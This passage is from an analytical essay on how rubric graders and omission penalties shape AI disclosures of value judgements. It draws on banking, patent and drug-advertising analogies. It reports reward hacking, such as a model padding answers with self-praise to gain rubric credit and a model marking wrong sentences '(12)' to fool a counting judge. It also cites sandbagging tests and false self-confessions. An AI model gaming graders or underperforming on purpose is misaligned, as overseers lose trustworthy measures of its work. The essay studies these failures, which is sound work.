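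The medical disclaimers are the closest thing in this study to value flags. Criteria for these disclaimers had 8.4% of the weight, and the share the model satisfied rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest rise of any category. The panel's safety ratings fell slightly, from 5.76 to 5.61, which suggests that the added disclaimers did not make the answers safer. A model trained to admit value judgements could plausibly learn to add many admissions without helping readers.

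The evidence linking presence criteria to worse answers is correlational. Among answers to the same prompt, those that satisfied more presence criteria tended to be longer, while satisfying absence criteria had almost no relation to length. The researchers never trained a model on the same rubrics with a different balance of weights, which they list as future work. They also ran each configuration only once, so another run might give somewhat different results, and they studied questions in medicine and science, not value flags.

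A comparison with HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, is consistent with their explanation but doesn't test it. In HealthBench, presence criteria carry 76.1% of the weight and absence criteria 22.5%. When the panel compared answers to HealthBench questions without using a rubric, it rated the trained model only 0.24 points worse overall, compared with 1.02 on the other questions. But the model had not trained on the HealthBench rubrics, and the questions were different, so the balance of criteria may not explain the smaller loss.

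### When the grader misreads the rubric

Graders also misapply rubrics by giving credit that a response hasn't earned, and a model in training can exploit this. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often the whole panel rejected credit that the training grader had just begun to give the model on a criterion, counting heavier criteria more. With the weak grader, this rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

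They then sorted 53,447 of these wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. The table lists the four most common types, with an invented example of how each could affect a value flag.

| Grader's mistake | Share of cases | A similar mistake with a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Credits one part of a requirement that has several | 32.9% | The flag names life satisfaction but leaves out the effect of using mood, and still gets full credit |
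| Credits the right topic instead of the required claim | 21.1% | "Well-being is a complex concept" gets credit for naming the measure |
| Infers a claim that the response never made | 17.9% | The grader knows that mood fell and assumes that the report says so |
| Accepts a claim without the required reason or qualification | 16.6% | The flag mentions the measure without saying why people might object to it |

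Giving credit for matching the topic is the second most common mistake, but it matters most for generic hedges because matching the topic is all they do. The boilerplate paragraph mentions value judgements, well-being and limitations but says nothing that could be false of this trial. A weak grader might therefore give it full credit even under a much better criterion, such as "identifies the value judgement that decided the result".

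A stronger grader would help a lot, since the weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one. Both made almost the same mix of mistakes, so the researchers suspect that the mistakes come from checking rubrics in general rather than from a particular model's blind spots. Models also sorted the mistakes into types, so the exact share of each type is somewhat uncertain.

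A response can also simply claim to have met the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) first trained a model to imitate answers that a teacher model had written to satisfy a rubric, then trained it with rubric-based reinforcement learning on science questions. By step 600, a keyword search found that 75.2% of its answers referred to the rubric or praised their own correctness, structure or length. When the researchers told the same grader not to give credit for such claims alone, the overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

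More than half of the apparent score therefore depended on the model's descriptions of its own work. A flag such as "this report is transparent about its value judgements" could raise a score in the same way, although it only sounds like an admission and doesn't disclose any judgement. The problem isn't inevitable. The keyword search flagged only 1.7% of the answers from a model that had gone through a different first stage, and that model's score barely changed when the grader ignored its descriptions of its own work.

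### Do graders simply like vague answers?

Generic hedges would have a further advantage if graders preferred vague writing whatever the rubric said. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested for this preference in reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. GPT-4o wrote two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, most of them about research on language processing. One version touched on many aspects of the topic without detail, while the other was about as long but went deeper into the aspect most relevant to the question. Four reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time on average, and they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

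The researchers suggest that vague statements attract fewer penalties in training data because they are harder to prove wrong. This would apply even more to a generic hedge. But the result calls for caution, partly because the human judges of vagueness were three of the researchers, a choice made because the questions needed expert knowledge. The vague answers were also broader, and the reward models may have scored them higher for that reason instead. If so, the models would score a long list of value commitments at least as high as a generic hedge.

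Other work describes the opposite preference. *BiasScope* (2026) defines a "specificity bias" as a grader model's preference for detailed information even when general information would be more relevant. The benchmark in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes a similar "concreteness" bias, a preference for answers with specific details such as numbers and complex terminology. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) compared the probabilities models assigned to a correct but generic completion of a sentence and to a specific but wrong one. Smaller models gave the generic completion a higher probability, while larger models favored the specific one. This result makes a general preference for vagueness less likely, although the experiment measured what models tend to write, not how they grade.

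These findings can all be right, because a grader might favour numbers in one comparison and breadth in another. Favouring numbers wouldn't reliably help readers either, because it would reward the flag that mood fell by 0.10 but also a flag that the analysis used a 5% significance threshold. The evidence on vagueness is therefore mixed, but the case against presence criteria doesn't depend on it. The boilerplate paragraph scored 0.9 with a grader that had no style preferences and only checked what was there.

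### Models that leave qualifiers out

There is also good evidence that model outputs include too little about uncertainty and limits. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models, the newest from early 2025, with the original scientific texts. A summary counted as generalised if it dropped quantities and referred to whole categories of people or things, turned past findings into present-tense claims, or turned a description into a recommendation.

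Six of the ten models generalised significantly more often than the abstracts they summarised, while the other four, GPT-3.5 and the three Claude models, didn't differ significantly from the abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared several models with human experts who had summarised the same 100 medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The AI summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion.

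In one summary, the model LLaMA 3.3 described the drug dulaglutide as an "effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. According to the original text, two specific weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, with no effect on body mass index. A doctor would want to know those details. The standard also counts less worrying changes, such as from "did not result in" to "does not increase". The researchers used each original text as the baseline and didn't assess whether the broader claim was justified.

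Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, found a related weakness when models had to express uncertainty. They gave nine models simulated predictions and asked them to pick one of seven phrases, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". The models often chose phrases that didn't match the numbers, even when the prompt explicitly stated the relevant statistics. The paper also cites an earlier study by Ulmer and colleagues in which models hedged little because they favoured decisiveness, and another in which models reported an average confidence of 94% however good their explanations were.

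Graders may share this preference for confident claims. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists model graders' bias towards an authoritative tone, even when the content is wrong. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people and two AI models to rate scientific claims such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Laypeople found these unqualified claims more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. A grader built on a similar model might not mark down an unqualified claim such as "the scheme improved well-being".

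It may seem that models can't both hedge too much and qualify too little. But a hedge and a qualifier do different things. A qualifier limits a particular claim, for example by saying who took part, what the researchers measured and for how long. A generic hedge limits nothing in particular. The invented trial can illustrate how a summary could lose the first and gain the second. A careful report might say:

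> Among participants who stayed in the trial, those in the part-time work scheme reported life satisfaction 0.20 standard deviations higher.

A poor summary might turn this into:

> The findings suggest that part-time work may improve well-being.

The summary has two hedges, "suggest" and "may", and sounds more cautious than the original, but it omits the measure, the size of the effect, the dropouts and the fact that the claim was about one scheme. Peters and Chin-Yee also found that overly broad claims often contained hedges such as "suggests" or "can lead to".

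Models also face different rewards in the two settings. Summaries don't usually earn points for caveats, and a person comparing two summaries may prefer the more confident one. Peters and Chin-Yee offer this as a possible explanation of their results. A rubric that asks for caveats changes the incentive, and in the medical study the share of satisfied disclaimer criteria more than doubled. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* likewise recommends criteria that reward appropriate hedging, as a partial remedy for graders who prefer a confident tone. But if a grader checks only that a hedge is present, and not whether it is appropriate, the most likely outcome is a report that states its finding too broadly and ends with a paragraph of boilerplate. For value flags, this prediction is an inference, because the evidence comes from summaries and medical answers.

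The evidence of missing qualifiers strengthens the case for some training, but it also suggests that a grader should check the headline claim as well as the caveats. A report may not need a flag if it states the finding as "the scheme raised life satisfaction but lowered daily mood".

### Generic disclosures by people

People respond to similar requirements in similar ways. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to add a statement about the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. The organisers asked reviewers to check whether the statement was adequate, but said that reviewers would not reject a paper for an inadequate statement alone. Researchers doing theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences for society. The same sentence would have fitted many of the roughly 1,900 papers the conference accepted that year.

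Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos later read a sample of the statements and found that some were far more specific than others. Some authors evidently thought hard about the question, though the rules gave them little reward for it. NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021.

Since the end of 2005, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required most listed companies to describe their main risks in their annual reports. The SEC told them not to present risks that could apply to any company, which is almost the same as the absence criterion in the invented rubric. But a company that omits a risk may be sued if things go wrong, while an unnecessary paragraph does it very little harm.

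When the Commission revised the rules, it cited research showing that the word count of risk sections had grown by more than 50% between 2006 and 2014, compared with about 10% for the rest of the report. Since 2020, companies have had to put generic risks at the end under a separate heading. If the section is longer than 15 pages, they must also add a summary of no more than two pages.

Specific risk disclosures seem to be more useful to readers. A 2016 study by Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu measured how often companies' risk sections named things such as places, organisations, dates and amounts of money. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more specific risk sections, and analysts were better able to assess those companies' risks. Companies choose how specific to be, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. A grader who checked only whether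 a report contained a risk section would have scored the specific and generic reports the same.

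## Why punishing omissions produces long lists

A company that could be sued over a missing risk has a reason to describe every risk it can think of. A model could learn to flag value commitments in the same way. Suppose a developer notices the boilerplate and replaces the presence criteria with a grader that can identify the decisive choices in a study. This grader gives no points for vague admissions and deducts points when the model fails to flag a decisive choice. The penalty seems sensible because a minister who never hears about daily mood loses more than one who reads an unnecessary sentence, but it also gives the model a reason to flag choices that probably don't matter.

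### How the penalty lengthens the list

Suppose the grader gives 1 point for each decisive choice the model flags, takes away *m* points for each one it omits, and takes away *k* points for each needless flag, meaning a flag on a choice that wasn't decisive. The model can't be certain which choices are decisive. If it gives a choice a probability *p* of being decisive, a flag earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*k* on average, and leaving the flag out earns −*pm*. Flagging is better when

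$$p-(1-p)k > -pm, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{k}{1+m+k}$$

Training makes habits that score above average more likely, so over many tasks the model's lists should drift towards this threshold even if the model never does the calculation.

Suppose that before running any alternative analyses in the invented trial, the model gives A (life satisfaction) a 0.60 probability of being decisive, B (equal weights) 0.30, D (dropouts) 0.15, F (carers) 0.10, C (the 5% threshold) 0.08 and E (that well-being matters) 0.01. The table shows which choices it should flag under four versions of the scoring rule. The last column gives the expected share of flagged choices that are decisive, assuming the model's estimates are right.

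| Cost of a needless flag (*k*) | Penalty for an omission (*m*) | Flag if *p* is above | Choices flagged | Share decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0 | A, B, D, F, C, E | 21% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.048 | A, B, D, F, C | 25% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 | A, B | 45% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | A | 60% |

When needless flags carry no penalty, the model lists everything, whatever the size of the omission penalty. A rubric with almost only presence criteria comes close to this case. With a small penalty for needless flags, an omission penalty of 4 lengthens the list from two items to five. An omission penalty of 24 would make the model include even the flag that well-being matters.

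Only A is decisive for the minister, so with *k* = 0.25 and *m* = 4 the five-item list scores 0 and a flag on A alone scores 1. But by the model's estimates beforehand, flagging only A would score −2.06 on average, because one of the other choices might turn out to be decisive, while the list would score about 0.25. The long list therefore results partly from the model's uncertainty. If the model ran the alternative analyses and lowered its estimates for B, D, F and C to 0.02 each, it would flag only A under the same penalty.

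If missing a decisive choice is really sixteen times as bad for the minister as a needless flag, she should accept several needless flags to avoid missing one. That makes the five-item list a reasonable choice, provided each needless flag does her the same small harm and leaves the other flags as useful as before. But suppose she takes in only two items from any list, chosen at random. By the model's estimates, the five-item list contains 1.23 decisive choices on average, of which she would take in 0.49, while a list of only A and B contains 0.90, and she would take in all of them. Putting the choices most likely to be decisive at the top would help a great deal, since she could read the first two and stop, but the scoring rule doesn't reward that ordering.

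### Banks that report everything

Economists have studied a similar problem in banking. Since 1996, American banks have had to file a suspicious activity report when a transaction looks like it might involve money laundering. The government can fine a bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal, but it doesn't fine banks for reporting innocent customers. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, Takáts (2006) mathematically modelled how banks behave under these rules.

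In his model, the bank first decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it sees a signal about each transaction, high or low, which is right more often than not. It then decides whether to file a report, which takes some staff time. The authority sees only whether the bank filed a report, not how strongly the bank suspected laundering, and decides how hard to investigate. If the authority proves laundering in a transaction that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

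Suppose that out of 1,000 transactions, 100 involve laundering, and the bank's signal is right 80% of the time. The signal is high for 260 transactions, of which 80 involve laundering, and low for the other 740, of which 20 do. If the bank reports only the 260, the authority can concentrate on those. If it uncovers the truth about 80% of the reported transactions and 7% of the others, it catches about 65 cases of laundering. If the bank reports all 1,000, the authority can't use the reports to decide where to look. Uncovering the truth about the same number of transactions, 260, would then catch only 26 cases, as many as if the bank had reported nothing.

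A heavy enough fine makes the bank report everything. About 2.7% of the low-signal transactions involve laundering, and the authority finds out the truth about 7% of unreported transactions. Leaving a low-signal transaction unreported therefore costs the bank 0.19% of the fine on average. If filing a report costs $100, the bank will report every transaction once the fine exceeds about $52,700. If monitoring costs another $100 per transaction, a fine below about $22,400 is too small to make monitoring worthwhile at these rates of investigation. Between the two amounts, the bank monitors transactions and reports only the high-signal ones.

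Takáts calls the resulting pattern an "information Laffer curve", after the curve that relates tax rates to tax revenue. As fines rise, prosecutions first rise and then fall back to their original level. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because the bank is paying for monitoring and reports that help nobody.

The model implies that fines should often be lower, and Takáts also suggests a period of immunity for banks with a good reporting record. His other remedy is to charge banks a fee for each report. Without this fee, there may be no fine that works. In the example, if monitoring costs more than 2.7 times as much as filing a report, any fine large enough to make the bank monitor also makes it report everything. Suppose monitoring costs $500 and a report costs $100. A fee of $100 per report would lower the ratio from 5 to 2.5, and some fine would then work. The authority could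 return the money to the banks as a group, since the fee's purpose is to make each bank think before it files.

A fee is plausibly necessary for an AI system, because writing one more flag takes almost no effort, while finding out whether a choice was decisive takes another analysis. The penalty *k* serves the same purpose as the fee, although it applies only to needless flags and Takáts's fee applies to every report. Applying his model to value flags is an inference.

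His finding that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful also seems to carry over. The reason is that the authority will then investigate more, so a bank that fails to report is more likely to be caught. A developer who hires a grader that detects more omissions likewise raises the expected penalty for an omission without changing *m*. If *k* stays the same, the lists will get longer.

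The comparison is limited because a flag can contain more information than a bank's report. In the model, reports destroy information because the bank can only report or not report, and cannot indicate how suspicious it is. If five flags each gave the result under the alternative, a patient minister could find the one with a negative result, which five bare mentions would not allow.

### The evidence on defensive filing

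Takáts compared his model with American data. Fines and restitution for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, according to one measure. In 2002 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects the reports, began to fine institutions for failing to file, and its fines reached $35 million in 2004. The yearly number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Yet prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained of "defensive filing" and worried that institutions had decided to "file more reports, regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

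These trends fit the model, but they don't show that excessive reporting caused the fall in prosecutions. Prosecutors may have changed their priorities, especially after the attacks of September 2001. The data also include only cases in which money laundering was the most serious offence, so a drug trafficking conviction that a report helped to secure might not appear. FinCEN's complaint is better evidence that banks filed reports to protect themselves, though an agency that has to read the reports may be quick to call them unnecessary.

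Evidence from Italy challenges the prediction more directly. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used confidential data on inspections and on the number and quality of banks' reports to compare changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, particularly when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

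So pressure to report doesn't always produce useless reports. This fits Takáts's model, in which stronger incentives improve reporting until they become excessive, because the Italian banks may have been reporting too little before the inspections. Inspections also differ from fines for omissions because inspectors can look at how a bank decides what to report. The Italian result suggests that a moderate penalty for omissions could improve a model that flags too few value judgements, but it doesn't show what a heavy penalty would do when extra flags carry no penalty.

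### AI critics and nitpicks

Developers of AI code reviewers have had to balance missed problems against needless comments. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that OpenAI's ChatGPT had written. They then rated critiques of that code on whether each one caught the inserted bug and whether it contained an invented bug or a "nitpick", which OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4’s mistakes with GPT-4* defines as a small, unhelpful complaint.

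Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the bug, but also more likely to include nitpicks and invented bugs. The researchers could adjust this balance by changing a fixed bonus for each problem a critique highlighted. The system generated several versions of a critique, predicted how highly people would rate each one, added the bonuses, and picked the version with the highest total. Raising the bonus produced more comprehensive critiques with more spurious complaints. In the scoring rule for flags, this corresponds to a bonus for every flag, including needless ones.

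Training also improved the balance. The researchers had told contractors to prefer critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks. A model trained on those ratings, without the bonus, caught more bugs and made fewer spurious complaints than a version of ChatGPT trained with similar resources. It was more cautious than the regular ChatGPT, though, and could be less comprehensive. Grading the whole critique seems to have discouraged padding, which counting only the caught bugs would not have done.

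People could also prune the lists. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some and less often added their own, and their critiques had fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than the model's. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience programming in Python and spent about fifty minutes on each review. A minister given a list of value commitments would probably have neither the expertise nor the time to prune it.

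Penalising needless comments too heavily can also suppress useful ones. The researchers ran a more cautious form of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a human reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person checked the answer using the critique, and in 24% of cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Without a critique, a second reviewer gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. Most of the reported problems therefore didn't lead to a much lower rating, but some were serious faults that the first reviewer had missed. The researchers said they didn't know what balance would be best for training.

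### Code review in 2025

By the end of 2025, OpenAI had chosen a balance for the code reviewer in Codex, its programming system. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they preferred to miss some bugs if that meant fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a noisy tool. They wanted comments that maximise

$$P(\text{correct}) \times \text{cost saved} - \text{cost of checking} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times \text{cost of a false alarm}$$

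Suppose fixing a real bug now saves ten hours, checking a comment takes one hour, and a false alarm wastes another hour. A comment is worth making only if the chance that it's correct is above 2/11, or about 18%.

Checking a comment takes the programmer time even when the comment is right, so a comment can be certainly true and still not worth making. The researchers give the example of pointing out a typo in a code comment in someone's personal research notebook. Flag E has the same problem, since the analysis indisputably assumes that well-being matters, but no reader would gain from being told so.

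They also found that better information helped. When GPT-5 saw only the code changes, it made many important comments but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole codebase and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems with fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for code review improved it further. A model that can run the alternative analyses might similarly produce shorter lists of value flags without missing more of the decisive choices.

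Even this reviewer's comments led programmers to change their code only 52.7% of the time. This is a rough measure of usefulness, because a programmer can ignore a good comment or make an unnecessary change. The figure also comes from the company that makes the tool.

Trębacz and colleagues argue that grading during training calls for different priorities from reviewing work for people. A training grader can be over-sensitive, because it is meant to catch as many mistakes as possible and no programmer has to read its false alarms. They warn against using the same system for both jobs, partly because a model that learns to score well with the grader may become overly cautious or write in a stylised way.

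This tolerance for over-sensitive graders is more dangerous when the model is learning to write flags. When the model writes code, it can satisfy an over-sensitive grader by writing more careful code. But if the grader penalizes every possible omission from a research report, the model can satisfy it by over-flagging, and the minister has to read the extra flags.

### Models that confess falsely

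Models sometimes report faults they don't have, even when nobody has trained them to over-report. In *Did you lie?*, a study of lie detectors, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about whether they had particular hidden behaviours. One set had 40 questions on each of four behaviours. Nobody had trained the three models in the table to behave in any of these ways, so the researchers counted an admission as a false confession.

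| Behaviour | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.5 27B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing academic citations | 20.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Avoiding requests that could harm animals | 20.0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Giving certain users overly positive feedback | 20.0% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Promoting itself over other models | 17.5% | 0% | 2.5% |

Over all 160 questions, Llama made 31 false confessions, while the two Qwen models made one and four. In a separate set of questions, Llama answered yes when the researchers asked whether it had a "hidden objective" and no when they asked whether it had a "secret objective". The two phrases mean almost the same thing, so its answers depended at least partly on the wording. The researchers concluded that Llama is unreliable at reporting on itself.

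Some of the confessions may be partly true. Language models sometimes invent citations, and a model could favour itself slightly without anyone having trained it to. But partial truth can't easily explain why Llama gave different answers about hidden and secret objectives.

The results don't show that rewarding disclosure causes false confessions, because the study didn't compare models before and after such training. Its questions were also about the models' own characters, and a model might be better at identifying choices in an analysis it has just written. The Qwen models' low rates show that a model doesn't have to confess falsely this often.

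The results do matter for how a developer collects flags. Suppose a developer gives a model a checklist of 40 possible value commitments, none of them decisive in the study at hand, and asks about each one. If the model wrongly answered yes as often as Llama did, it would produce about eight needless flags before any reward had encouraged them. An omission penalty would then make it answer yes even more often. The developer could measure this starting rate by testing the model on studies with no decisive choice, then repeat the test after training to see whether the rate had risen.

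### Patent applicants who cite everything

People applying for American patents must tell the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) about any earlier inventions and publications they know of that are relevant to whether they deserve a patent. If a court later finds that they deliberately concealed something important, it can refuse to enforce the patent. The law firm McDonnell Boehnen Hulbert & Berghoff, in *USPTO Institutes Additional Fees for Large Information Disclosure Statement Filings*, recalls the traditional advice to patent lawyers: "when in doubt, cite it." Lawyers had reason to follow it, because adding a document cost very little and leaving one out could put the patent at risk.

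In 2011, the federal appeals court that hears patent cases made deliberate concealment harder to prove, partly because applicants were sending the patent office more material than it could usefully consider. In terms of the scoring rule, the court reduced *m*. But applicants still lost almost nothing by citing another document, and very long lists were still common more than a decade later, as the rule predicts when *k* is close to zero. Nobody knows how long the lists would have been without the decision.

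The patent office has now tried charging for long disclosure statements. According to Sterne Kessler's *New Information Disclosure Statement Fees Apply to Reexamination and Reissue*, the office found that about 13% of the statements contained more than 50 items, and that large statements cost it $10 million a year. It complained that many included "clearly irrelevant, marginally relevant, or cumulative information". An article in the National Law Review adds that about 4% listed more than 200 items and that the office was giving examiners about 80,000 extra hours a year to deal with the large statements.

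Since 19 January 2025, patent applicants have had to pay a fee each time the number of documents they have cited in an application passes 50, 100 or 200, as Mondaq's *Detailed Guidance on New USPTO IDS Size Fees* explains. The count covers the whole life of the application, so applicants can't avoid the fee by splitting a long list into short ones. Foley & Lardner's *New IDS Requirement USPTO Fee Setting Proposal* (2024) lists proposed fees of $200 at the first threshold and $300 at each of the other two, or $800 in all.

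This resembles Takáts's fee for reports, but its incentive to shorten lists is uneven. An applicant with 51 documents has a reason to remove one, while an applicant with 150 would have to remove 50 to save anything. Applicants who have passed 200 can add more at no further charge. The fees are also small compared with the value of many patents, so a cautious lawyer might pay rather than cut documents.

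The fee is also the same for useful and useless documents. If the fifty-first document is the one that shows the invention isn't new, citing it costs as much as citing an irrelevant one. McDonnell Boehnen Hulbert & Berghoff warn that the fee could create ethical difficulties for lawyers and reduce the quality of patents. The patent office could avoid this by charging only for irrelevant documents, but it would have to read every document to identify them, which is the work it wants to reduce. If the decisive choice is already known, a grader can penalise only needless flags. Otherwise, it could still penalise length, but that would discourage some of the flags that readers need.

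The office hoped the fee would encourage applicants to filter out irrelevant material, but no study of its effects appears to have been published. JD Supra's *Strategic Prosecution in 2026* still discusses more selective lists as something companies might adopt. A fall in the average number of citations wouldn't by itself show that the fee had worked, since applicants might also be leaving out important documents. Researchers would also need to check whether examiners had become better or worse at finding the documents that should have stopped a patent.

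## How a true flag can hide the choice that mattered

A patent examiner can overlook the one document that matters even though the applicant cited it. Similarly, a reader can miss the decisive choice in a report among its other disclosures.

### Four ways to bury Choice A

The minister needs to know that the part-time work scheme raised life satisfaction but lowered daily mood. The four flags below are true and mention life satisfaction, but each would probably leave her thinking the scheme simply did people good.

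| How the report buries the choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Puts it last among trivial items | "This analysis assumes that well-being matters, uses a 5% significance threshold, does not count carers as unemployed and measures well-being by life satisfaction." |
| Words it neutrally | "Life satisfaction was used." |
| Leaves out the consequence | "We measured well-being by life satisfaction, although some researchers prefer daily mood." |
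| Files it under "Uncertainties" | "We measured well-being by life satisfaction. Results for daily mood differed, and future studies could explore why." |

The list gives the measure no more weight than the significance threshold. "Life satisfaction was used" sounds like a technical detail rather than a choice someone made. The sentence about researchers who prefer mood shows that researchers disagree, but the minister might assume that both measures gave similar results, since nobody has told her otherwise.

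The heading "Uncertainties" is misleading because the system ran the analysis for mood and got an effect of −0.10. People still disagree about whether mood or satisfaction matters more, and further studies of the scheme won't settle that.

Suppose a grader checks only whether the report mentions that it measured well-being by life satisfaction. Even if the grader makes no mistakes, it will give full marks to all four flags, and also to the good flag when it appears under the headline that gives the result for mood.

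All four would fail a criterion that also required the result under the alternative. But a model could meet that criterion by printing "daily mood: −0.10" in the ninth row of a table in Appendix C. The grader would also have to check where the flag appears and whether the model still claims in the headline that the scheme "improved well-being", because the minister may copy that headline into a speech without the flag.

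### Where a confession mentions the fault

OpenAI's work on training models to report their own faults includes a way to distinguish full admissions from mentions made elsewhere. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a confession as a second output that the model writes after its answer. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault does not reduce the reward the model earned for its answer.

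The model begins a confession by listing the objectives a good answer should have met and analysing whether it met each one. It then lists uncertainties and conflicts, including any judgement calls. The researchers tested confessions on several evaluations, each with its own definition of bad behaviour, and had a separate judge model sort the confessions into five categories. The table gives an invented example of each category based on the trial, assuming that one objective was to write a headline that holds for both common measures of well-being.

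| What the confession does | Equivalent in the trial |
|---|---|
| Says that the behaviour made a specific objective fail | "The headline fails this objective, because the effect is negative for daily mood." |
| Admits the behaviour elsewhere, such as under uncertainties | "We used life satisfaction, and results for mood differed." |
| Says that it is unsure whether the behaviour occurred | "We are unsure whether the headline depends on the measure." |
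| Does not mention the behaviour | Nothing about the measure |
| Claims that the behaviour did not occur | "The headline holds for both measures." |

When the bad behaviour occurred, the researchers count a confession as good only if it admits that the behaviour caused an objective to fail. A grader that checked only whether the behaviour was mentioned would also accept an admission listed among the uncertainties, and so would treat a buried flag the same as an informative one.

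Training made the confessions better by this standard. When a model had behaved badly, it became more likely to admit that it had failed to meet an objective and less likely to say it was unsure. When it had not behaved badly, training made little difference, because the untrained model was already right most of the time. OpenAI reported these results on its own work and used a model to do the sorting.

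Results seemed to get worse on one evaluation, which tested for sandbagging, meaning deliberately doing badly on a test. In this evaluation, the developer would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. After training, the model admitted a failed objective in fewer confessions. When the researchers read the confessions, they found that most of these were borderline cases, in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it was trying to stay below the threshold. "We measured well-being by life satisfaction" is incomplete in a similar way, because it describes what the system did but leaves out the fact that makes it important.

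Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the reward for a confession. Cheating may be the best strategy on a hard programming task, but a model that has cheated can easily show how, and a judge can check one admitted fault more easily than it can search for unknown ones. In one experiment, the model had to write sentences of set lengths for a judge that was bad at counting, and it learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have twelve words. As training went on, the judge got worse at detecting failures in the answers, but the confessions became almost perfectly accurate even though the same judge graded them.

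This argument only partly applies to value flags. Counting the words settles whether a sentence has twelve, but measuring life satisfaction breaks no instruction, and showing that this choice decided the result takes another analysis. The format could even encourage buried flags, because judgement calls belong under uncertainties and conflicts. A developer could prevent this by including an objective that the decisive choice would violate, as in the table, but someone would have to think of that objective first. Barak and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, that a model might confess honestly to what people ask about but not to things they didn't know to ask about.

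### Irrelevant facts weaken relevant ones

Burying a flag matters only if readers miss it or give it too little weight. Psychologists have studied the related question of how unimportant information changes the way people use important information.

In 1981, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley published experiments on what psychologists call the dilution effect. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) describes one in which people predicted a student's grades from how many hours a week he studied. People drew strong conclusions when they learned that he studied 3 hours, or 31. When they also learned something irrelevant, such as how many plants he kept, they moved their predictions closer to the average, sometimes dramatically.

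Tetlock and Boettger found the effect again with 160 students, who predicted either a student's grades or whether a psychotherapy patient was a child abuser. Facts counted as irrelevant only if at least 80% of a separate group thought them useless for the prediction. One such fact was that the student played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month.

Irrelevant facts had more effect on participants who knew they would have to justify their predictions to others. These participants also made more use of additional relevant facts, so accountability seems to have made them use more of all the information they were given without getting better at telling what was useful. A minister who must defend her decision in parliament might therefore read a long list more carefully and still be more misled by it. But the experiment had only ten people in each condition, so the size of the effect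 is uncertain.

One explanation is that people expect others to tell them only things that are relevant. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005) tested this with descriptions of a product. Irrelevant information diluted people's judgements, but not when the researchers gave them reason to doubt that the usual rules of conversation applied. This result suggests that a minister might discount trivial flags more easily if she knew that the system lists every choice automatically. She might also start to skip the whole list.

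The effect also depends on which facts are added. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart argue that irrelevant facts weaken a prediction when they make a person seem less typical of the relevant category. Learning that the idle student keeps plants may weaken the prediction by making him seem less typical, while learning that he sleeps until noon might strengthen it. None of these experiments tested value flags.

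### Minor side effects beside serious ones

Drug advertisements are a closer comparison, because minor side effects are relevant but unimportant, like most of the choices in the invented trial. American rules require these advertisements to list serious side effects and the most frequent ones, many of which are minor. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017) tested the effect of such lists in six experiments with 3,059 Americans, reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements*.

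In one experiment, 804 people listened to an advertisement for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard the full 78 seconds, and half heard a version three seconds shorter that left out nausea, dry mouth and constipation. The researchers then ran similar comparisons with printed information about other drugs, including an invented one called Xylopinol. In every comparison, people who saw or heard the full list rated the side effects less severe overall on a scale from 1 to 7.

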